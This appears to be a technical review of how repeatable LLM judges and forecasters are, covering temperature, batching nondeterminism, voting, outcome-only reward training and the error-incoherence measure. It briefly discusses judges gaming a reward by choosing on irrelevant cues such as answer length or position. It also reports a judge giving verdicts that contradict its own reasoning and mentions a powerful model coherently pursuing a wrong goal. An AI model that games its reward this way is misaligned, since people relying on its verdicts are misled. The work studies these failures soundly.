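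The two studies probably differ so much on repeatability mainly because they used different *temperatures*. A model gives each candidate for the next word a probability, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely one. If two candidates have probabilities of .70 and .30 at a temperature of 1, the first rises to about .80 at 0.6 and to 1 at zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier used 0.6, at which two runs would still choose differently in this example about 32% of the time. Norman and colleagues used zero, and they cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1.

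Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that have it, whereas Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges explained their MT-Bench verdicts before giving them. Haldar and Hockenmaier kept only the 761 MT-Bench comparisons that at least two people had rated, while Norman and colleagues used all 2,391. The scale also matters, because a judge with three or five options can give inconsistent answers in more ways than one that answers yes or no.

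The same runs can look more or less consistent depending on the statistic. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's three runs on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict every time on 61.3% of cases, and alpha was .563. If the remaining cases split two to one, two runs agreed on about 74% of cases on average. Comparing the alpha of .563 with another study's 95% exact agreement would greatly overstate the difference between the judges.

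Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. But the models themselves probably don't explain most of the gap, because Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are closely related, yet their MT-Bench alphas were .265 in one study and .954 in the other.

### A stable score with unstable verdicts

High repeatability isn't guaranteed at temperature zero either. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts. The judge saw each pair in both orders and each time chose one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded a win, loss or tie for GPT-4.1 mini. The answers, instructions and judge version stayed fixed.

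GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 over three runs, but on average two runs gave different outcomes on 21.2% of prompts. The changes mostly cancelled out: between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moved away from it. Someone who uses the individual verdicts as training labels can't ignore these changes, but a developer who wants to know which model is better overall mostly can. Even so, the three runs would have placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28 models.

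Most changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of prompts. Changes were also concentrated in close cases. Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer, and found that outcomes changed on 43.4% of prompts where the judge had no preference, but on only about 5% where its preference was strong.

The design partly explains why the rate of 21.2% is so high. Yorke chose two models of similar quality, so many cases were close. Each outcome also combined two verdicts, and a slight preference in one order was enough to turn a tie into a win. Counting those cases as ties reduced the rate only to 19.3%. In *Reliability without Validity*, the same judge model had alphas of .955 and .891. Yorke's closest equivalent, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for small disagreements, was .763.

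The judge was much more consistent when it gave only a label. Reruns changed 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes under the four versions of the instructions that asked for only a label, compared with 17.7% to 21.2% under the four that asked for reasoning first. With the original judging criteria, the label-only version also dropped other instructions, including one to check for errors, so the lack of reasoning may not fully explain the difference. The share of ties also rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Some of these ties may hide a position preference, because a judge that picks the first answer in both orders gets an average of zero, which Yorke counts as a tie.

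Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. In a pilot study, the rate was almost identical in the two answer orders, at 2.86% and 2.89%, so position preference didn't explain the variation. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts, but the set of top-ranked models was the same in all ten runs. For two noisier judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

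### Why temperature zero doesn't remove variation

At temperature zero, a model always chooses the word with the highest score, so its output can differ between runs only if the scores do. The scores can differ because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example. A computer that adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

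Companies that host models usually process requests from many users together, in a batch. The size of the batch changes with demand and affects how the computer divides up the arithmetic, which can cause tiny rounding differences. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), argues that this variation in batch size is the main reason hosted models give different outputs for the same request. When two words have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different word and may reach a different verdict.

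Ayyagari lists batching and hardware differences among the likely causes of the variation, but didn't test them. The variation can disappear when a researcher controls the computer. Yorke cites a 2024 study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty that found none in locally run judges at temperature zero.

### What voting repairs

Running a judge several times and taking the most common verdict reduces variation between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each judge three times on SummaC and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries. A majority vote over the three runs raised balanced accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. The gain was smallest for Qwen 3, the most repeatable of the three models.

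For numerical scores, averaging $k$ runs multiplies achievement by

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r_{JJ}}}$$

If $r_{JJ}$ is .265, averaging three runs raises achievement by 40%. If it is .95, the gain is less than 2%.

Voting makes a judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. If a judge is right on 70% of runs for a particular case, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. If it is right on 30% of runs, the majority is right 22% of the time. Voting changes nothing on a case that splits evenly, and Yorke's results suggest that much of the instability is in cases close to an even split. Voting over reruns in one order also cannot correct a preference for the first answer, because the judge has to see both orders to correct that.

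Switching off random sampling also removes variation, but the verdict can differ from the one a majority vote over sampled runs would give. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of opening with an argument that leads to A, and a 30% chance of opening with each of two arguments that lead to B. Then 60% of sampled runs end in B, but with sampling off the model always picks the most likely opening and ends in A. On SummaC, accuracy with sampling off was 0.2 to 0.7 points below that of the average sampled run. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off hurts performance, although the drops were no larger than the usual variation between runs.

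### Repeatable but wrong

Qwen 3 8B and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally repeatable on JudgeBench, with alphas of .979 and .974. But reruns alone would not show that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed much more closely with the correct answers, with a kappa of .875 compared with .289 for Qwen 3 8B.

Tiwari found the same gap in a second small, locally run judge, Qwen2.5-7B. It repeated its scores on 92.3% of responses, compared with 97.3% for LLaMA-3-8B, but it was somewhat more accurate. Its correlation with human ratings was .340, compared with .275 for LLaMA-3-8B, and its scores were about 10 points too high rather than 23. Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of question. LLaMA-3-8B's correlation with human ratings was .592 on factual questions and .026 on mathematics.

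LLaMA-3-8B's scores typically varied by less than a third of a point from run to run but differed from the human ratings by almost 28 points on average, so its error-incoherence must be close to zero. Response length didn't explain the disagreement with people, since controlling for it barely changed the correlations. The two judges correlated .531 with each other, more than either did with the human ratings, so they probably shared some mistakes that averaging their scores wouldn't remove. The responses came from GPT-2, a very small, old model, and the correlations might be different for better writing.

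### Repeatability in people

Human professionals aren't perfectly repeatable either, but there is no single figure to compare with these. Ashton (2000) reviewed research on test–retest reliability in medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. The average differed between fields, and between studies of internal consistency and studies of stability over time. The research varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* describes a typical experiment, in which 33 undergraduates rated 50 hypothetical utility plants twice, two weeks apart. People may remember their earlier answers or change their minds, whereas a rerun of a model starts afresh. Benchmarks for language models rarely help, because they usually record how well people agree with each other, not with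 themselves. On MT-Bench, the alpha between people was .478 and Qwen 3's alpha with itself was .563, but the two figures measure different things.

### Why released models can't show the effect of reward

These results do not isolate the effect of outcome-only reward. On MT-Bench, the two reasoning models Haldar and Hockenmaier tested were about twice as repeatable as Llama 3.1, and outcome-only reward usually plays a large part in training reasoning models. But the three models also differ in size, training text and the length of their reasoning. The model labelled DeepSeek-R1 was trained to imitate another model's answers, so reward shaped it only indirectly.

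The ranking of judges by repeatability depends on the setup. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most repeatable of Ayyagari's four judges, changing 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the less repeatable. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Haiku 4.5 was slightly less repeatable than Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks. The studies used different cases, instructions and hosting arrangements, and any of these could have reversed the order. A difference in repeatability between released models is therefore very weak evidence about how their developers rewarded them. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training, with the same cases and settings, as a few studies of position flips have done.

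## Do judges trained only on correct verdicts become more or less consistent?

Two experiments measured how often the same judge's verdict flipped when the answers were swapped, before and after training with outcome-only reward. Flips became less common in both. These experiments are the closest to a direct test, and they count against the idea that such reward makes judges less consistent. But on some pairs, the flips stopped because the judge began choosing the wrong answer in both orders, and the reported results of neither experiment include how often the judge gives the same verdict when an identical case is rerun.

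### J1 before and after training

Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, on their 22,000 pairs (17,000 from chat requests and 5,000 from mathematics problems). The model wrote five judgments of each pair, and GRPO compared their rewards. One version of the judge saw each pair in a single random order and earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. Another saw both orders and earned a separate reward for each. A third also saw both orders but earned a reward only when it was right in both.

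The researchers then tested the judges with random sampling switched off on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The table's "neither" columns contain the remaining pairs. The judge got most of these wrong in both orders, though in a few it probably gave no readable verdict.

| 8B judge | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips | PPE: neither | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips | JudgeBench: neither |
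|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% | 32.3% | 37.4% | 30.3% |
| Reward per verdict, one order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 30.5% |
| Reward per verdict, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 42.0% | 27.7% | 30.3% |
| Reward only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 45.4% | 26.0% | 28.6% |

Rewarding correct verdicts reduced flips on PPE Correctness by about seven points, whether the judge trained on one order or both. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by eight or nine points, so the judge became both more consistent and more accurate. Its average accuracy across the two orders rose from 54.4% to 58.0% after training on one order and to 58.8% after training on both. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so its smaller differences could easily be due to chance, such as the drop from 27.7% to 26.0%, which is a difference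 of six pairs.

Rewarding the judge for being right in both orders reduced flips on PPE Correctness by another eight points compared with showing it both orders and rewarding each separately, but average accuracy stayed about the same, at 58.3%. A judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy doesn't change if half of its flips become right in both orders and half become wrong in both. The actual split was close to even, with the share right in both rising by 4.8 points and the share wrong in both by 3.3.

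The incentives may explain this. Suppose a judge can't tell which of two answers is better. Under the ordinary reward, always picking the first answer earns .5 on average, and so does guessing, so the reward doesn't discourage a position preference. If the judge is rewarded only for being right in both orders, always picking the first answer earns 0 and guessing separately each time earns .25 on average. Picking the longer answer earns .5, because the judge then chooses the same answer in both orders and is right half the time. On pairs like these, the stricter reward favours choosing by some feature of the answer, even an irrelevant one, over choosing by position. Whitehouse and colleagues didn't test whether their judge did this.

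The JudgeBench results suggest that a position preference survived training. Before training, the judge's accuracy was 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other. The version rewarded separately in each order had a smaller gap in the same direction, 63.1% against 51.4%. In the other two versions the gap reversed, to 48.3% against 59.4% and 52.3% against 64.6%. Because the pairs are the same, the most likely explanation for the reversal is that the judge switched from favouring one position to favouring the other.

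A judge can also have a low flip rate but poor accuracy. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs but with preference optimisation, flipped on only 25.7% of PPE Correctness pairs. But it was right in both orders on only 37.3%, and its average accuracy of 52.7% was below that of the untrained Llama model.

### What the flips leave open

Reliance on position is unusually easy for outcome-only reward to correct. When the order is random, position has no relation to the right answer, so a judge that relies on it loses reward on pairs it could otherwise have judged correctly. But relying on length earns reward if the better answers in the training pairs tend to be longer. A fall in flips is therefore weak evidence that the judge relies less on length, tone or formatting, and it doesn't show how much weight the judge gives relevant cues.

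The flip rates also don't measure variation between sampled runs, because the researchers switched sampling off. In a separate test, they sampled 32 judgments of each PPE Correctness pair at a temperature of 1 and took the most common verdict. This raised accuracy from 59.2% to 61.9% for the 8B judge and from 72.9% to 73.7% for a 70B one, which is indirect evidence that some variation remained. But they didn't report voting results for the untrained models, so we can't tell whether training had reduced the variation.

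*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures a judge's consistency by calling it five times on each fixed response and criterion, then averaging the agreement over the ten possible pairs of calls. The paper uses this to compare ways of asking for a verdict. Running the same procedure on a judge before and after training would provide the measurement missing from J1.

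Whitehouse and colleagues also varied how much the training allowed the judge to explore. Adding an *entropy bonus*, which rewards varied output, lowered the share of JudgeBench pairs the judge got right in both orders from 42.0% to 39.4%. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made almost no difference (42.9%). This fits the theory that less varied output helps consistency, although the bonus also made the judge's reasoning longer and more repetitive.

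Another version of J1 scores one answer at a time, so the order of the answers can't change its verdict, but it can give both the same score. Training reduced these ties on PPE Correctness from 25.1% to 9.4%. The share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 42.9% to 53.8%, and the share it ranked wrongly from 32.0% to 36.8%. The judge learned to separate answers it had previously scored alike, and it ranked them correctly more often than not.

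### A second judge, and a way to link the orders

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, ran a similar comparison on CompassJudger-7B, which was already a specialised judge. They built about 10,000 pairs from logic and mathematics questions and trained the judge in several ways, including GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts and a small reward for correct formatting, and imitation of judgments written by a larger model.

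They ran their tests on JudgeBench and their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs. We calculated the average accuracies in the table from their figures, counting each flip as half right.

| Judge | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips | JudgeBench: average accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench: right in both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench: flips | ReasoningJudgeBench: average accuracy |
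|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1% | 31.1% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 53.4% |
| Imitation | 42.9% | 37.1% | 61.4% | 33.0% | 42.9% | 54.4% |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 52.0% | 26.6% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 24.5% | 53.6% |
| Reward with linked orders | 56.9% | 18.9% | 66.3% | 45.0% | 19.5% | 54.8% |

Rewarding correct verdicts again reduced flips, by about five points on one test and seven on the other, but average accuracy hardly changed. On ReasoningJudgeBench, about half of the pairs that stopped flipping became right in both orders, and the rest became wrong in both. Counting only pairs that were right in both orders would show an improvement of 3.6 points, nearly all of it from consistency rather than better judgment.

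Imitating a larger model had the opposite effect on consistency. Flips rose by 6 points on one test and 11 on the other, even though the judge learned from complete worked examples of how to reason, which contain far more information than a right-or-wrong score. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger model's text was too unlike the judge's own output, and that learning from a teacher limits the judge to the teacher's ability.

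Xu and colleagues' method links the two answer orders during training. Ordinary GRPO treats each order as a separate question. If a judge always picks the first answer, all its judgments are right in one order and wrong in the other. Every judgment then gets the same reward as the rest of its group, so the reward gives no training signal, even though the judge is completely biased. Xu and colleagues sampled 16 judgments in each order and also compared all 32 together. Half the judgments in the combined group are right, so the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

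That explanation is incomplete. Using only the combined comparison left the rate of flips almost unchanged (30.6% and 31.4%), and the large reduction appeared only when they added the comparison within each order. The specialised training also made the linked judge worse at some other kinds of comparison. Its score fell from 83.3 to 77.8 on a test of helpfulness and safety and from 70.0 to 67.7 on long answers to open-ended questions, though it rose from 64.2 to 66.9 on summaries.

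Xu and colleagues interpret flipped verdicts on hard cases as random guessing, and they warn that judges trained with reinforcement learning still guess. But without rerunning the same cases, we can't tell guessing from a steady preference for one position that determines the verdict when the judge has little other basis for choosing.

Results for other reinforcement-trained judges are harder to use. Xu and colleagues tested JudgeLRM and RM-R1 only after training. RM-R1's 32B version judged 54.3% of JudgeBench pairs correctly in both orders, slightly fewer than Xu and colleagues' own 7B judge. The 7B versions of JudgeLRM and RM-R1 scored 33.7% and 16.3%, but both had systematic problems with output format, so the low scores may have little to do with judgment. For DeepSeek-GRM-27B, Whitehouse and colleagues list 59.8% accuracy on PPE Correctness for a single verdict and 63.2% for a vote over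 32 runs guided by a second model. Its verdicts evidently still varied after training, but without a figure from before training, we can't tell whether they varied more or less than before.

### Training on written reasons

If people learn judgment tasks better from information about the cues than from outcomes, annotators' reasons might help a model in the same way. Hong and colleagues made the closest comparison, using Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Their reason-trained judges imitated a teacher model that had seen the annotators' explanations. One version learned from every word, while the other learned only from the 30% of words where the explanation had raised the teacher's certainty least, which left several suitable criteria available to the judge.

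| Category, 30B judge | Outcome-only reward | Reasons, every word | Reasons, selected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Focus | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Code | 79.7% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Mathematics, RM-Bench | 95.6% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| Mathematics, RewardBench 2 | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety, RewardBench 2 | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |

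Training judges on written reasons improved results in chat, factuality and focus at both model sizes, but in code and mathematics outcome-only reward did about as well or better. On one safety test, outcome-only reward did better by at least four points with the larger model but worse with the smaller one. When the 30B judges chose among drafts of creative writing, the drafts picked by the outcome-trained judge beat reference answers 55.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the best reason-trained judge.

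These explanations are only partly like task information, because an annotator's note describes what mattered in one case and the judge still has to generalise from it. The training methods also differ in more than content, because the teacher provides a separate signal at every word.

The content does seem to matter, though. Hong and colleagues replaced the short notes with detailed lists of criteria, written by Claude Opus 4.8, that were almost eight times as long. When the 4B model learned from every word, its accuracy on factuality fell from 68.4% to 61.7%, just below the outcome-trained judge's 62.7%. The longer lists may have made the deciding criterion harder to pick out.

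Hong and colleagues measured only accuracy, from one sampled verdict per case, so their results don't show that written reasons make a judge more consistent.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* combines reasons with outcomes more directly. The researchers turned annotators' explanations into checklists and measured the share of each checklist's points that a judge also raised. After training with outcome-only reward, this share fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate creative-writing set. They then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the checklist, so a judge needed both to get any reward. Compared with outcome-only reward, this raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14B judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30B judge.

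The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. This looks like the failure Hammond and Summers described, in which a judge has sound criteria but poor control over how it applies them. However, it appeared when the researchers removed the reward for outcomes. Outcomes sometimes disrupted people's judgment when they already had good information, whereas here the reward for outcomes seems to have kept the verdict consistent with the reasons.

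### Forecasters and noisy outcomes

A judge's training label may be debatable, but the outcome of a real event is noisy in the way that outcomes were in the human experiments. An event with a 30% chance of happening sometimes happens, and a forecaster who said 30% then looks wrong. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14B reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting market Polymarket. The model saw recent headlines and gave a probability $\hat{p}$. Its reward was

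$$R = -(\hat{p} - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For the event with a 30% chance, an honest forecast of 30% loses .21 on average and a forecast of 0% loses .30.

Standard GRPO can reverse that preference. Suppose a group contains just these two forecasts. The forecast of 0% scores .09 better if the event doesn't happen, and the forecast of 30% scores .51 better if it does. But GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which turns both differences into the same advantages, +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse. The forecast of 0% is better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +.4, and training pushes the model towards it.

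The trained models behaved much as in this example. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread, the share was 7.9%. Noisy outcomes had made the first model overconfident, which is a steady bias, rather than making it hesitate between rules, as they may do in people.

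Removing the division caused a different problem. Some of the model's reasoning became garbled or switched between English and Chinese, though this doesn't necessarily mean its forecasts were erratic. Both problems became milder with penalties for such text and a much larger training set. This version's average squared error was .192, compared with .215 before training and .151 for the market, and its calibration error fell from .089 to .054. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which builds on this line of work, also reports better accuracy and calibration. Neither accuracy nor calibration measures how much a forecast changes when the model answers the same question again.

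In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured a form of consistency before and after training. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 open-ended questions drawn from news articles, such as who would become a country's next prime minister, and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The reward on the open-ended questions combined correctness with a score for stated confidence. The starting model had already had some reinforcement learning, so the study tests the effect of additional training rather than a first exposure.

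They then gave both models sets of related yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028 and checked whether the probabilities were consistent. A reworded question should get the same probability, and the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. They used two measures of violations, and lower scores are better on both. The first, *arbitrage*, is based on the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. The second, *frequentist*, allows for some noise in the forecasts.

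| Check | Arbitrage, before → after | Frequentist, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | .030 → .020 | .157 → .131 |
| Event and its opposite | .043 → .063 | .198 → .271 |
| Both of two events | .016 → .004 | .063 → .037 |
| Either of two events | .022 → .019 | .094 → .120 |
| Average of all ten checks | .031 → .026 | .172 → .165 |

The overall improvement was 15% on one measure and only 4% on the other. The main text gives 44% and 19%, which doesn't match these detailed results. Forecasts varied less with changes in wording, but the probabilities of an event and its opposite became less consistent with each other.

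More random variation can't easily explain the result, because it would have made both of those checks worse, but a growing lean toward high or low probabilities could. A forecaster who adds five percentage points to every probability still gives the same answer to a reworded question, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 110%. Chandak and colleagues don't report whether the sums were above or below 100%, so the model may instead have become worse at handling questions about something *not* happening.

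## Does reasoning before the verdict make judgments less repeatable?

Outcome-only reward could also reduce consistency indirectly. Developers usually rely on it to train models to reason at length. A model samples every word of its reasoning, so longer reasoning gives two runs on the same case more chances to diverge. Training might make a model's answers more consistent at any given length of reasoning but less consistent overall, because the model now reasons for longer.

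Judges seem to repeat their verdicts less often when they write out their reasoning first, although reasoning often makes them less sensitive to the order of the answers. The best-known evidence that long reasoning makes errors more random is harder to interpret, because its measure of randomness can rise even when a model becomes more repeatable.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran each model many times on the same questions and split its error into squared bias, which comes from its typical answer, and variance, which comes from differences between runs. Over a set of questions $q_i$, *error-incoherence* is the share due to variance:

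$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

At 0, the model makes the same errors on every run. At 1, its typical answers are all correct, and it errs only when it departs from them.

If each run scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average squared error on a question that a model gets right with probability $p$ is $1-p$. This splits into a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is $p$. A model that is right on 90% of runs therefore has an error-incoherence of .90 on that question, and a model that is right on 10% of runs has .10. Yet the two models are equally repeatable, since two runs of either one agree 82% of the time.

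The same thing can happen over a whole test. Suppose a smaller and a larger model each answer 100 yes-or-no questions many times.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always right | 50 | 88 |
| Questions always wrong | 30 | 2 |
| Questions right on half of runs | 20 | 10 |
| Total error | .40 | .07 |
| Squared bias | .35 | .045 |
| Variance | .05 | .025 |
| Error-incoherence | .125 | .36 |
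| Agreement between two runs | 90% | 95% |

The larger model has half the variance of the smaller one, so its judgments are more repeatable. Its error-incoherence is still almost three times as high because its bias is lower by a much larger factor.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have less error and more error-incoherence at the same time. They wanted to know what kind of failure remains as models improve. That question matters to someone worried about a powerful model that steadily pursues the wrong goal, but it is different from whether a judge gives the same verdict twice.

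### Longer reasoning, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs scored by unit tests (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would mind being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. On the two multiple-choice tests, they ran the model three times with each of ten random sets of example questions in the prompt, so the variance there includes any sensitivity to the examples.

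In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Bias and variance both grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster. Accuracy fell too, so the questions with longer reasoning were also harder.

To separate length from difficulty, the researchers then split the runs on each question at the median length, or the median number of actions for SWE-bench. The longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves. This is stronger evidence than the sorted questions provide. If total error is about the same, a larger share of variance means more variance, so the problem in the example above largely disappears.

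On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. Length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Deliberately increasing models' reasoning budgets had a different effect from natural variation in reasoning length. It improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, for every model except Sonnet 4. In models where both total error and this share fell, variance itself must have fallen too.

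Averaging samples reduced variance much more. The researchers sampled 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same, as the theory of averaging predicts.

### When the usual answer is right

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) object to how Hägele and colleagues calculated error-incoherence when comparing model sizes. The comparisons used multiple-choice tests, where each run produces a single letter. The calculation gives that letter a probability of 1 and each of the others $10^{-12}$ instead of zero, because zero has no logarithm. It then finds the typical answer by averaging the logarithms over runs and rescaling the result into probabilities.

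Suppose eight of nine runs choose A and one chooses B. The logarithm of $10^{-12}$ is about −27.6, so the average is −3.1 for A and −24.6 for B. After rescaling, A's probability is almost exactly 1. If A is correct, the typical answer has virtually no error, and the error from the one run that chose B counts entirely as variance. If B is correct, most of the error counts as bias.

Graham and colleagues ran the released code on invented votes over three options. We added the last column, which shows the share of pairs of runs that agree.

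| Votes for the right answer | Votes for wrong answer B | Votes for wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 78% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | .125 | 78% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | .997 | 28% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | .940 | 25% |

The models in the top two rows are equally repeatable but have very different scores. The model in the bottom row does no better than guessing, and its score is lower than that of the model that is right eight times out of nine.

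Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of runs that are wrong. A question the model always gets wrong adds to the denominator but not the numerator. When a larger model gets such questions right, the fraction rises, even if the larger model changes its answers less often. In the 100-question example, this version of the measure would be about .25 for the smaller model and .71 for the larger one.

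Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data:

- the entropy of the answers
- how often two runs disagree
- how often a run departs from the most common answer
- how often the model misses a question it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in both Qwen3 and Gemma 3. But all four alternative measures were lower for the largest model in those two families and in Llama 3. The same was true on GPQA, both overall and on its hardest fifth.

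We know of no published reply from Hägele and colleagues. They had already found similar trends when they split the error in other ways, but that doesn't answer the objection. The squared-error version in the 100-question example uses no logarithms and still rises as a model becomes more accurate.

The alternative measures are the better guide to repeatability, and they suggest that larger models are more consistent. The objection is weaker against the comparison of long and short runs on the same question, where accuracy was similar. Graham and colleagues' re-analysis concerns model size and doesn't test that result.

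### Judges with and without written reasoning

None of these tasks involved comparing or grading answers. The closest test for judges is the five-call comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B decided whether medical and scientific answers met one criterion at a time. The judges gave a verdict alone, a critique and then a verdict, or a verdict and then a critique. Their verdicts were most repeatable when they gave no critique.

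This agrees with Yorke's finding that far fewer outcomes changed on reruns when GPT-4.1 gave only a label. It doesn't mean judges should stop explaining their verdicts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, putting the critique after the verdict gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, it also made verdicts least sensitive to whether the instructions told the judge to be strict, neutral or lenient. A critique written after the verdict can't affect it, so any difference from the verdict-only format must come from the change in instructions. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned before answering in all three formats.

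The results differ when researchers swap the order of the answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, once with an explanation before the verdict and once with the verdict alone. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the two orders gave conflicting results, including changes between a win and a tie.

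| Judge | Easy: explanation first | Easy: verdict only | Hard: explanation first | Hard: verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Mean of all 13 | 14.7% | 16.6% | 41.3% | 43.6% |

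Without explanations, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set, but only seven did on the hard set. Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker judges need the reasoning and the strongest can do without it. GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit that explanation, because it was among the least consistent judges on the hard set and improved by more than eight points without explanations.

Most of these conflicts are probably not random variation. When Feng and colleagues raised the temperature of a small Qwen3 judge from 0.1 to 0.9, its conflict rate on the hard set stayed between 37.8% and 37.9%. They also ran a judge 20 times on each of 800 pairs and estimated that at least 97% of its verdicts matched its most common verdict for that pair. At that level of agreement, two runs on the same pair would differ at most about 6% of the time. The table is therefore mainly evidence of how much judges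 rely on answer order.

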